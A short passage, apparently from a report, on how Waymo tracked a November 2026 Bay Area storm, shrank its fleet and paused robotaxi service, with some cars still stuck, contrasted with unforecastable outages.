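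Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area on November 18, 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Forecasters can predict a storm, but a company has no time to take its cars off the road before a substation fire or an earthquake.
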